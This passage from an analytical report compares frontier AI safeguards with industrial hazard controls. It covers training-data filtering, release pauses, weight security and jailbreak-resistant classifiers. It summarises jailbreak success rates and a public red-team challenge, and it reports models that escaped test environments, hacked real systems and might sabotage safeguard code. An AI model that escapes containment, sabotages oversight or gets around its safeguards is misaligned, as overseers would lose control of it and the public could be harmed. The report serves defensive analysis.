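About half of the respondents (50.7%) also knew of a case in which a manager was aware of a defeated safeguard, and 21.3% had seen the manufacturer's own employees defeat one during installation or servicing. In companies where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. DGUV also gives an accident rate of 36.8% for the tolerant companies and 17.9% for the others, apparently the share of respondents who knew of an accident from a defeated guard. The survey cannot show that tolerance caused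 the accidents, since companies with awkward machines may have more of both. But the machines in both groups came with guards, and whether the guards stayed in place depended partly on the people in charge.

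## Removing the hazard: filtered training data and withheld models

The top two tiers, elimination and substitution, are attractive because they remove the dangerous machine instead of relying on a guard that workers can defeat. For frontier AI, elimination includes not building a model, and substitution includes giving users a less dangerous one. Companies do some of both. Several filter dangerous material out of the text their models learn from, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held back or delayed models they considered too risky.

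### Filtering the training text

A model acquires facts about pathogens from its training text, and filtering removes the passages containing them before training starts. The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI models.

The filter has two stages. The first searches every training document for keywords that an existing language model extracted from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats. About 92% of training documents contain too few of these keywords to need the second stage. In that stage, a small classifier scores the remaining documents and rejects those above a set threshold. The classifier can keep a harmless biology paper that shares vocabulary with a dangerous one. It used less than 1% of the computing used to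 train the model.

The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (learned numbers), on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model learned from unfiltered text. For the strictest filter, the researchers skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keyword list caught, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. They then tested the models with questions on subjects such as dual-use virology, which are harmless but close to what a weapon maker would need to know. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original four-option test, so they also used a harder format that doesn't show the model the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably drop.

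O'Brien and colleagues next tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the filtered models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over about 10,000 weight updates. The models substantially resisted this throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much retraining as models with leading safeguards added after training. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the added safeguards.

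The filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them, and they did well on a 1,000-question test when the researchers supplied passages containing the answers. A chatbot with web search could recover some of the missing knowledge in the same way, though a person could run that search without the chatbot. A further safeguard that scrambles the model's processing of harmful topics blocked the answers drawn from supplied passages. No safeguard the researchers tested withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

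### What it costs to put the knowledge back

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps of retraining is not very much in absolute terms, because anyone equipped to run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats the same figure as the amount needed to restore the lost performance, and estimates that the computing would cost less than $100. This estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text. Getting that text may be the larger obstacle, since document collections and tests of the kind O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make.

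This obstacle does not apply to protein models, which biologists use to predict the effects of mutations. They learn from protein sequences instead of prose, and most of the relevant sequences are public. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models without viral proteins. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at predicting others, but retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most $79. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models, though nobody has tested that yet. Each result comes from a single training run.

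In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to deepen the gap in a model's knowledge by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They did this because a model can learn from fragments, as an early OpenAI model did when it picked up basic French from stray phrases in English pages. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Ordinary training would have needed only 1/7,000 of the computing to match the medical ability of their largest filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters. When they filtered whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size.

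A model that is behind by a factor of 7,000 can catch up with much less training than that number suggests. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured this directly, again with medicine. They also tested a new method that trains on filtered text but, after every 50 ordinary steps, takes one step on the removed documents with the goal reversed, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how much medical text each model needed before it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

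| Method | Tokens needed, 113 million parameters | Tokens needed, 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

Suppression increased the retraining required in the larger model about 20-fold, and unlearning added little even to a model that had never seen most of the material. All these amounts are small in absolute terms, since 100,000 tokens is roughly the length of a novel. They are not comparable with the 305 million tokens in the biothreat experiment, because that experiment tested whether models could answer questions, while these amounts are based on how well models predicted papers. The direction of the evidence is encouraging, but no experiment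 of this kind has used a model anywhere near frontier size.

### Why facts are easier to remove than habits

O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies to explain why filtering does less against toxic language. Researchers in those studies filtered out toxic and other harmful text, gave the models safety training, and found that some became easier to attack than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on what the model has to learn. The facts needed to alter a virus are precise and appear in a small share of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A model needs no precise knowledge to insult someone or try to comply with a harmful request, and it may even need some exposure to abuse to learn to avoid it.

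This is a hypothesis, but one later result fits it. Rathi and Radford tested whether models with little medical knowledge would be harder to train to refuse medical questions. They found that these models learned to refuse better than models trained on unfiltered data.

If the hypothesis is right, filtering can remove only part of the hazard. A readiness to mislead a supervisor or delete files looks more like a habit than a body of facts. None of these experiments covered hacking. It requires precise knowledge, but much of that knowledge is also ordinary programming, so a thorough filter would probably make the model a worse programmer. There is a hint of this problem in Glarou and Jaggi's largest models, where filtering out medicine damaged answers to biology questions much more than answers to general ones.

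O'Brien and colleagues also point to a likely reason why adversarial users can easily reverse unlearning. Earlier research suggests that later training typically puts a thin "wrapper" around a capability and leaves the capability intact, much as the print shop might seal a drum of solvent but keep it on site. A little more training removes the wrapper, often within a few hundred steps. Filtering is closer to never ordering the solvent, so it leaves much less for further training to uncover.

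### What survives when a company publishes the weights

Some companies let anyone download their models' weights. Users can then remove most safeguards as easily as someone who stole the weights could, and the company cannot see this or recall the copies. Filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that still work, because the filtered knowledge is missing from the weights themselves. It remains in place unless a user makes the effort to reverse it.

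Maiwald and colleagues report that developers use filtering widely, and cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 as examples. Developers also excluded viral data when training Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two biological models with public weights. However, O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether a filter eliminates a capability or only removes the most obvious documents.

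Filtering comes closer to elimination when a model's weights stay private, because customers cannot freely retrain the model on thousands of dangerous documents, although they can still paste one into a prompt.

### Anthropic's pause on releases

The second way to eliminate the hazard is to withhold a model from the public. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced such restraints in an essay that Johnson (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company found that its classifiers for detecting misuse fell below the standard that more capable models require, so it has paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it improves the classifiers. It also delayed full internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

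Anthropic separately delayed the start of pretraining, the initial learning from text, from November to January for its next model, which does not exist yet. According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the aim is to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows users' intentions and human values. The company described this delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident, and may extend it. Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to the release, but they are a delay to pretraining. The release pause will end when a condition is met and has no set end date.

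Anthropic can end both. It decides what standard its classifiers must reach and whether they have reached it. Outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, now have "employee-like access" to its models, but the reports do not mention a veto. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. It also says that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong", and the release pause is currently voluntary.

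An earlier pause of this kind ended after about two months, when an engineering control replaced it. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed a model called Mythos but kept it from the public, partly because it was so good at getting around cybersecurity defences. In June the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, as Fortune (2026) reported. Fable 5 came with classifiers that block answers in high-risk areas.

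The November pause has the same structure, since it will end once better classifiers are ready. NIOSH accepts a weaker control while an employer installs a stronger one, but here the stronger measure is the temporary one. Pausing is still better than releasing the model with poor classifiers, but the public's long-term protection will depend on third-tier controls.

### Models that stay inside the company

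Withholding a model from customers does not remove the hazard if employees still use it, just as a print shop that stops selling its solvent still exposes its own staff. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff were making heavy use of an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work (tasks the model carries out with some independence) and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company had no plans to release the model.

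Such a model is a hazard to the company because it works on the company's own systems. It can write flawed or sabotaged code that damages the safeguards, and it can pass its faults on to a successor it helps build. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait before a new model contributes to the next one. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days when the new model is significantly more powerful.

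A model withheld from customers can also harm people outside the company. A thief could take the weights, and the model can cause damage by itself during testing. Johnson reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments in the summer of 2026, and that some hacked real systems while pursuing an objective. Amodei accepts part of this argument. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reports a proposal to make companies assess the risks when they start developing a model and again before they deploy it internally.

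However, a company can identify, train, monitor and dismiss its employees, and it has far fewer employees than potential customers. Guide 51 makes a similar distinction between workplaces and homes. Withholding a model should therefore greatly reduce deliberate misuse, even though the hazard remains. It does much less to protect against a model that misbehaves unprompted, because that model is already running inside the company, where it has the most access.

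Withholding a model also works only for a limited time. O'Brien and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models with public weights tended to trail the best private ones by six to twelve months, so a capability that one company holds back may soon be available elsewhere.

Deciding not to train a model goes further, because a model that does not exist cannot be stolen, misuse its access or influence its successor. Anthropic also stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after incidents reported in July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). A partly trained model already exists, so pausing its training removes less of the hazard than not starting. Of the restraints Anthropic announced in November, the pretraining delay is the least visible to customers. It is also the only one that eliminates a hazard for both staff and outsiders,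 though only while the delay lasts.

### A weaker model in place of a stronger one

Customers still have AI during a pause. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay leaves Anthropic's current models available. Keeping customers on an older model that lacks a newer one's dangerous capabilities is substitution in the proper sense, though the older model still needs its own safeguards.

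Selling a restricted version of the same model under a different name is an engineering control. Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, have the same underlying architecture and differ mainly in their output controls, as Quartz (2026) reported. Vetted organisations get Mythos 5 without some of the classifiers. If the classifiers on the public version fail, the user has access to much the same capability.

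Developers could offer a real substitute by building two versions of a model, one with dangerous knowledge and one without it. Trusted users could receive the complete version and everyone else the reduced one. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that concentrates dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training, so that the developer can remove that part. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a variant for private models, in which a company trains the model on filtered data and gives only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

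All of these choices can be reversed, just as the owner of the print shop can go back to solvent ink, but some are harder to reverse than others. Restoring filtered knowledge requires the weights, suitable data and retraining, or at least someone who supplies the missing text. Making up for a cancelled training run takes months. Releasing a finished model requires only an executive's approval, and every week of waiting costs the company sales. Filtering therefore belongs in the top tier for specialist knowledge in a private model, provided that tests confirm the model lacks that knowledge. Withholding a finished model protects the public as well as elimination would while it lasts, but it is an administrative control because it works only as long as the people in charge keep choosing it.

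## Protecting model weights from theft

Withholding a model, or releasing it behind classifiers, protects the public only as long as the company controls the weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without either restriction and without paying to build it. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, according to a study of weight security by the US research organisation RAND (2024) that several AI companies cite. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

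Theft would also remove the difference between a public model and a restricted one. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary on the company document of the same name, notes that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 without any classifiers.

Weight security usually counts as an engineering control, but it consists of many measures, and the label fits some better than others.

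### How the main barriers work

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), released in May 2025 with the model Claude Opus 4, describes safeguards against misuse by customers and theft of the weights, known together as ASL-3. The safeguards against theft include more than 100 controls. Anthropic's shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 Protections*, describes many of these controls as established practice elsewhere and one, a limit on outgoing data, as more specific to weights.

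Limiting how fast data can be transferred out slows theft because frontier model weights run to terabytes. Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at ten megabits per second, which gives security software far more time to notice and block the transfer. The limit applies to everyone, including an intruder with a stolen password. But it mainly delays theft, so it also needs a reliable way to detect it, and it doesn't stop a competitor from imitating the model by training on its answers. In 2025, Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and expected them to make undetected theft very difficult only later. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed heatedly. Some thought the approach extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive.

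Under two-person authorisation, an employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. If nobody does anything, the weights stay locked. This is an advantage over a respirator, which protects a worker only if they wear it. A thief with one stolen account can only request access. But each approval is a human decision, and a colleague who approves whatever a trusted teammate requests provides little protection.

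An allowlist of approved software stops a company laptop from running any other program. An employee who opens an infected attachment doesn't have to recognise the danger, because the malware never starts. Anthropic claims only that the list, together with monitoring software on its devices, blocks less sophisticated malware. A more skilled attacker can exploit a flaw in an approved program. The list also protects only the devices the company manages. RAND cites the breach of LastPass, a password manager, which began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. A fix had existed for more than two years.

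Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing uses hardware to decrypt them only inside a protected part of the processor that other software on the machine can't read. Even an administrator with full control of the server should then see only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, although the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. Amazon states that the servers it uses for AI now have such properties throughout, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies. Anthropic did not mention confidential computing in its 2025 account, which covered only selected measures.

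Compartmented access gives each employee only the permissions their job requires. In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for several clearance levels and for research tools that let staff work without direct access to the weights. These plans are still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). This resembles Wayne's example of withholding the database keys from junior developers. RAND's experts disagreed about how few people should have access. Some said that weights can't be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Anthropic's plans also included fake weights as decoys. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open these, so anyone who does is probably an intruder.

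The companies do not assign these measures to tiers. The placements in the table are new and are based on who has to act for each measure to work.

| Measure | Passive or active | Whose lapse defeats it | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | Passive, though someone may have to investigate an alert | Engineers who set the limit too high or exempt a connection | Engineering |
| Two-person authorisation | Active, but access stays closed by default | The approver, or two employees acting together | Administrative, with an engineered lock |
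| Approved software list | Passive for the user, active for whoever approves programs | Staff who approve an unsafe program, or employees who work on their own devices | Engineering |
| Hardware-protected computing | Passive | The chip's designers, or staff who decide which code may read the weights | Engineering |
| Compartmented access | Passive once in place, but each new permission is a decision | Managers who grant too much or never withdraw it | Engineering where software enforces it, otherwise administrative |
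| Decoy weights | The alert is passive, the response active | Analysts who ignore the alert | Between engineering and administrative |

Staff can also grant exceptions to most of these measures. In 2025 Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its next steps. Some exceptions are hard to avoid while a company is installing new barriers, but they are worth tracking. Security measures that slow researchers down create the same temptation to bypass them as the factory guards in the German survey.

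The barrier also depends on other companies. Partners that run Anthropic's models on their own systems have to maintain equivalent controls, and a lapse by their staff can also expose the weights. To some extent, the barrier depends on the models too. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine code changes, including in the repositories that hold weights and security systems, though mostly for less sensitive files. Any flaw Claude misses there weakens the protection around its own weights.

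### RAND's five levels of security

To work out which thieves a set of security measures would stop, RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins, and asked experts which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It then defined five security levels (SLs), each of which includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
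|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
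| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Limits on output built into hardware, confidential computing, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

The number of layers matters because the failure rates of independent layers multiply. If each of four layers lets through one attack in ten, all four together let through one in 10,000. But if one administrator can turn off all four, this calculation no longer applies, because bribing that person defeats every layer.

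The security levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed less about the higher levels. On the top two, opinions ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to thinking that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for engineering controls in workplaces, which comes from studies that counted injuries. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now provides a first version of a detailed standard for that level.

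ASL-3 doesn't correspond exactly to any of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic designed it to stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and untargeted attacks by states. It excludes states that target the company specifically and any insider who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to cover insiders. Anthropic widened the insider exclusion in May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3. Before then, it excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

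Anthropic's reason was that the weapons threat ASL-3 addresses involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to result from a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past the safeguards, than from theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. That is a reasonable argument about the number of possible thieves, but one thief could pass the weights on to many people. This reasoning also means that Anthropic does not claim ASL-3 will stop the employees whom two-person authorisation is meant to check.

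### What companies plan and what they recommend

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and separates the company's own plans from its advice to the industry. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that every developer take precautions against opportunistic theft at this stage, such as central control of software updates.

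Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry diverge for more capable models. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. For the industry as a whole, it recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. Once models can automate AI research, it recommends the same level of security for the industry, along with controls that restrain even malicious insiders, including the chief executive. Its own plan for that stage includes ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, but completing them would not by itself mean that the company had reached SL4.

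Anthropic explains the gap as a collective action problem. If one developer paused to put strong safeguards in place while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. This argument applies more to pausing than to security, because a company can secure its own weights whatever its competitors do. But it also applies somewhat to security, since RAND expects SL4 to require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the lower levels, and strong security at one company prevents less misuse if someone steals an equally capable model from another.

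Anthropic also decides when its SL4 recommendation applies. In May 2026 it changed the threshold for new weapons from models that can "significantly help" attackers to those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. It said the change was meant to track the threat more closely. In August, Anthropic assessed that its models may significantly help such attackers but do not meet the new threshold, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

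In the version of its framework that METR quoted in December 2025, Google DeepMind used security levels modelled on RAND's. It recommended level 2 for models that add substantially to the danger from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, level 3 for models that accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that automate it. It stressed that the whole frontier AI field would have to adopt level 4 and, like Anthropic, did not commit to reaching that level alone. Its target for weapons was also lower than Anthropic's, since RAND did not design level 2 to stop insiders or major criminal groups.

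OpenAI took a different approach in the framework that METR quoted. For models with "High" capability, it required six kinds of practice:

- threat modelling and risk management
- defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection
- access management
- secure development and supply chains
- operational security
- auditing and transparency

A company could have all six and still lose its weights to a competent criminal group, so the list is a weaker indicator of the result than a level is. OpenAI also required additional safeguards during development for models with "Critical" capability. It had no such models at the time and expected to update the framework before it had any.

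### Leaks and procedural failures

RAND counted at least one case before mid-2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024.

A leak at Anthropic in March 2026 involved documents instead of weights. Curry (2026), in *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises ‘Unprecedented’ Security Concerns*, reported that the documents described Mythos as the company's most capable model yet and warned of the cyber risks. A limit on outgoing data offers little protection against this kind of leak, because even a slow connection can transmit a few pages of text in moments. Such a limit also does little to protect research know-how. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a short conversation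 can reveal some of it. Protecting it depends much more on compartmented access and on what employees choose to say.

Anthropic also disclosed errors in its own training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes in its risk report on Mythos Preview, an early version of the model. It did not consider them a significant safety risk at that level of capability, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* says the company's after-the-fact monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. These weaknesses lie in processes and coverage, the parts of weight security that most resemble administrative controls. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also redacted an incident in the August report, so the public cannot tell what failed.

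Good barriers can be irrelevant if copies of the weights exist outside them. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still on researchers' laptops, but expects this to become less common. A company with weights on laptops falls short of RAND's SL2, however well it guards its data centre.

### Secrecy and outside checks

Companies have a good reason to keep quiet about these measures. A thief who knew the traffic limit could stay just below it, and one who knew which employees approve access would know whom to deceive or bribe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) is more than 100 pages long, and its appendix on weight security takes up about two. The company redacted the preceding appendix entirely, including its title.

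The same secrecy protects companies with weak security from criticism. xAI states in its policy, quoted by METR, that its standards are sufficient to prevent a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical model information. A company could publish that sentence whether its barriers were excellent or poor. The figures that companies do release mostly measure effort. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, which met its target of 5–10% but does not show whether a thief would succeed. The FAR.AI speaker could give only a personal estimate of companies' security levels because companies do not publish them.

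Anthropic already pays for some outside checks. It holds general security certifications, several of which required audits, and says outside auditors suggested important improvements to the design of its ASL-3 controls. Its policy also calls for a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company published its reports on time without testing whether anyone can copy the weights.

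The policy requires a full external review of a risk report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, has been able to request such a review in other cases. After the August report, The Next Web wrote that the Trust had not done so.

Reviewers can examine secret material without making it public. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, along with other materials. METR then published its own assessment, including a section on the redactions. Weight security could be reviewed in the same way, and much of it lends itself to practical tests whose results would give a thief little help:

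- **Copying.** Testers try to move a decoy file the size of the weights out of the secure network, and the auditor reports whether the company stopped them in time. RAND includes attempts of this kind in SL4.
- **Access.** The auditor samples the access records, checks that a second person approved each request, and reports how often approvers refused one. A refusal rate of zero would suggest that approval is a formality.
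- **Stray copies.** The auditor searches laptops and partners' systems for weights that should not be there.
- **Exceptions.** The auditor counts the exemptions in force and reports how long they have lasted, without identifying them.

The auditor could then publish the RAND level the company had reached and the date of the test, but not the settings. Readers would learn much more about how well the weights are protected from criminals and careless employees than from states, because RAND expects the most capable states to have methods that security experts do not yet know about and so cannot test.

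## Refusal training and classifier guards against weapons misuse

Few of the people who might misuse a model could steal its weights. It is much easier to open an account and ask the model for help. To keep models from helping with chemical or biological weapons, AI companies rely mainly on refusal training and classifier guards. Both are meant to stop the same requests from the same people, so they are easier to compare than most AI safeguards.

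Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers the half of ASL-3 that addresses misuse by customers rather than theft of the model. The company assumes that someone with a basic scientific education would need dozens of answers, spread over weeks or months, to make the kind of weapon these safeguards target. That person would need a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that works for most questions in the field and still produces detailed, correct answers. A jailbreak that works for only one question would help much less.

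This assumption determines what Anthropic measures. The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an attacker may be stuck at only one or two steps, in which case a single good answer could help a lot. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough, but it considers such cases less likely.

### How a model learns to refuse

Before refusal training, a model continues whatever text it receives, so it answers dangerous questions as readily as harmless ones. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, lists three methods for changing this, which developers can combine.

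In supervised fine-tuning, staff collect examples of requests with good replies. Some examples pair a dangerous request with a refusal, and others pair a harmless request on a similar subject with a full answer, so that the model doesn't learn to decline every question about viruses. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make replies like these more probable.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two answers to the same request, a person marks the better one, and a second model learns to predict such choices. The developer then trains the first model to write answers that the second one scores highly. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human marking with feedback from a model that compares answers with written principles.

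All three methods work from examples, so the model has to generalize to requests the examples don't cover. The Frontier Model Forum calls it an open question whether such methods can reliably deal with robustness problems.

### Engineering control or staff training?

Refusal training has most of the features that NIOSH looks for in a good engineering control. It is part of the product, it acts close to the source, and it requires nothing of users, who cannot opt out. It is present in every product that uses the model, including those without a classifier. It can also cover every kind of harmful request, whereas Anthropic's guards against weapons misuse deliberately cover only a few uses. The Frontier Model Forum counts changes to a model's training as technical measures, which it distinguishes from administrative ones such as policies.

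Refusal training relies on learned conduct that has to hold under pressure, as when a bank trains its telephone staff not to reveal account details to a fraudster who keeps calling with better stories. A developer can train a model on far more examples than any employee would sit through, and the model doesn't get tired. But every copy of the model has had the same training, so a wording that works on one copy will probably work on all of them, whereas a fraudster who deceives one clerk has to start again with the next.

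The better comparison depends on how well the training resists jailbreaks, and in early 2025 it resisted them poorly. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test in which 86% of computer-generated jailbreak attempts succeeded against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by its training. A few months later, Anthropic wrote that many highly effective universal jailbreaks were publicly known for most models without classifiers.

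The 2025 public competition that Ziosi and colleagues cite, which produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on production models, supports the same conclusion. It is weaker evidence about weapons because it also covered other subjects. The figure is also a count rather than a success rate, and one weakness can produce thousands of successes once participants find it.

Newer models are harder to assess. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of five AI judges re-examined every apparent success, which counted only if at least four agreed. Fable 5 is released to the public with classifiers attached, so a test of the public product measures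 the model and its classifiers together. Testing the refusal training alone requires running the model without the classifiers, which needs Anthropic's permission.

The three sorting questions place refusal training in different tiers for different users. Refusal training changes the model's behaviour but leaves the knowledge in place, so it isn't substitution. It acts without any person deciding to use it, which favours the engineering tier, although the model still has to respond correctly to each new request. The deciding question is who can lift it, and in 2025 users could do so with published methods. Refusal training therefore belongs in the administrative tier, alongside staff training, when the user is a determined weapon maker. It remains an engineering control against someone who asks once out of curiosity and gives up.

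Refusal training would belong in the higher tier against skilled attackers too if a company showed that they needed weeks to get past a current model with its classifier guard turned off.

### How a classifier guard screens a conversation

Anthropic's guards, called Constitutional Classifiers, are language models too, but they only have to recognise certain content. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company builds them. Staff first write a "constitution", a set of rules that separates content to block from content to allow. They then produce training examples from these rules, train the classifier on them, and check that it still responds to harmful requests.

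The guards screen both the user's messages and the model's replies in real time. More powerful classifiers check conversations afterwards for jailbreaks. These can be slower and use more computing because no customer is waiting for them.

The doubts about refusal training also apply to classifiers, since they too learn from examples, but less strongly. A classifier has a narrower task than a model that must be helpful about everything else. It can examine the answer itself, so disguising the request gains the attacker little if the answer is still recognisably dangerous. It is also separate from the model, so staff can replace it without retraining the model, and an attacker has to get past both, though whether the two tend to fail together is a separate problem.

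A classifier guard can sometimes fail and still count as an engineering control, just as an industrial safety trip can, provided attackers cannot easily get around it. Most of the published evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which built the guards and graded most of the tests itself.

### The first results

Anthropic tested two early versions of its classifier guards. The prototype withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people but refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. The updated version was more practical and cut the success rate of computer-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* reports this as an "81.6% reduction", but that is the difference in percentage points, and the relative reduction is about 95%.

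This is equivalent to an odds ratio of about 0.007, the measure used in the injury studies, compared with 0.28 for engineering controls in the review by Dyreborg and colleagues. The two figures measure different outcomes, blocked answers in a laboratory test and prevented injuries. But the test compares the same model with and without the barrier, and the effect is too large to dismiss.

The updated guard also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%, according to the research paper that TechRadar quotes. A service with a million requests a day would refuse about 3,800 more of them.

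People can invent attacks that a fixed test set does not include. A group of 405 invited testers spent more than 3,000 hours on the prototype, and Anthropic reported that none found a universal jailbreak that drew out answers nearly as detailed as an unguarded model's on most questions. The company then opened a version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons. HackerOne, which runs Anthropic's bounty platform, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that there were more than 300,000 chat interactions and that four winning teams shared $55,000. One of those teams passed every level with a single universal jailbreak.

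HackerOne counts 339 participants, but Anthropic says 339 is the number who got past the first question. Only four reached the end. Anthropic estimated that each of them needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even those who had passed seven questions needed at least three more hours for the eighth, so their methods did not carry over easily from one question to the next.

Successful jailbreaks also tended to produce poorer answers. Graders gave points for specific details, and across the eight questions the answers that passed averaged 4.8 points, compared with 7.0 for a model without safeguards. Anthropic calls the unguarded score "consistently much higher", but on one question the jailbroken answers scored slightly better, at 4.8 against 4.4. The company notes that participants moved on once they had enough points to pass. Someone who wanted the information would have kept going,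 so the test probably exaggerates how much a jailbreak degrades the answers.

Participants in the challenge received feedback on whether their answers were correct, which made the task easier than it would be in real life. But the task was also harder in one way, because the classifiers that Anthropic later put into its products were smaller and had to cause fewer false alarms. The company acknowledges that they might be less robust for those reasons.

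### What went into production

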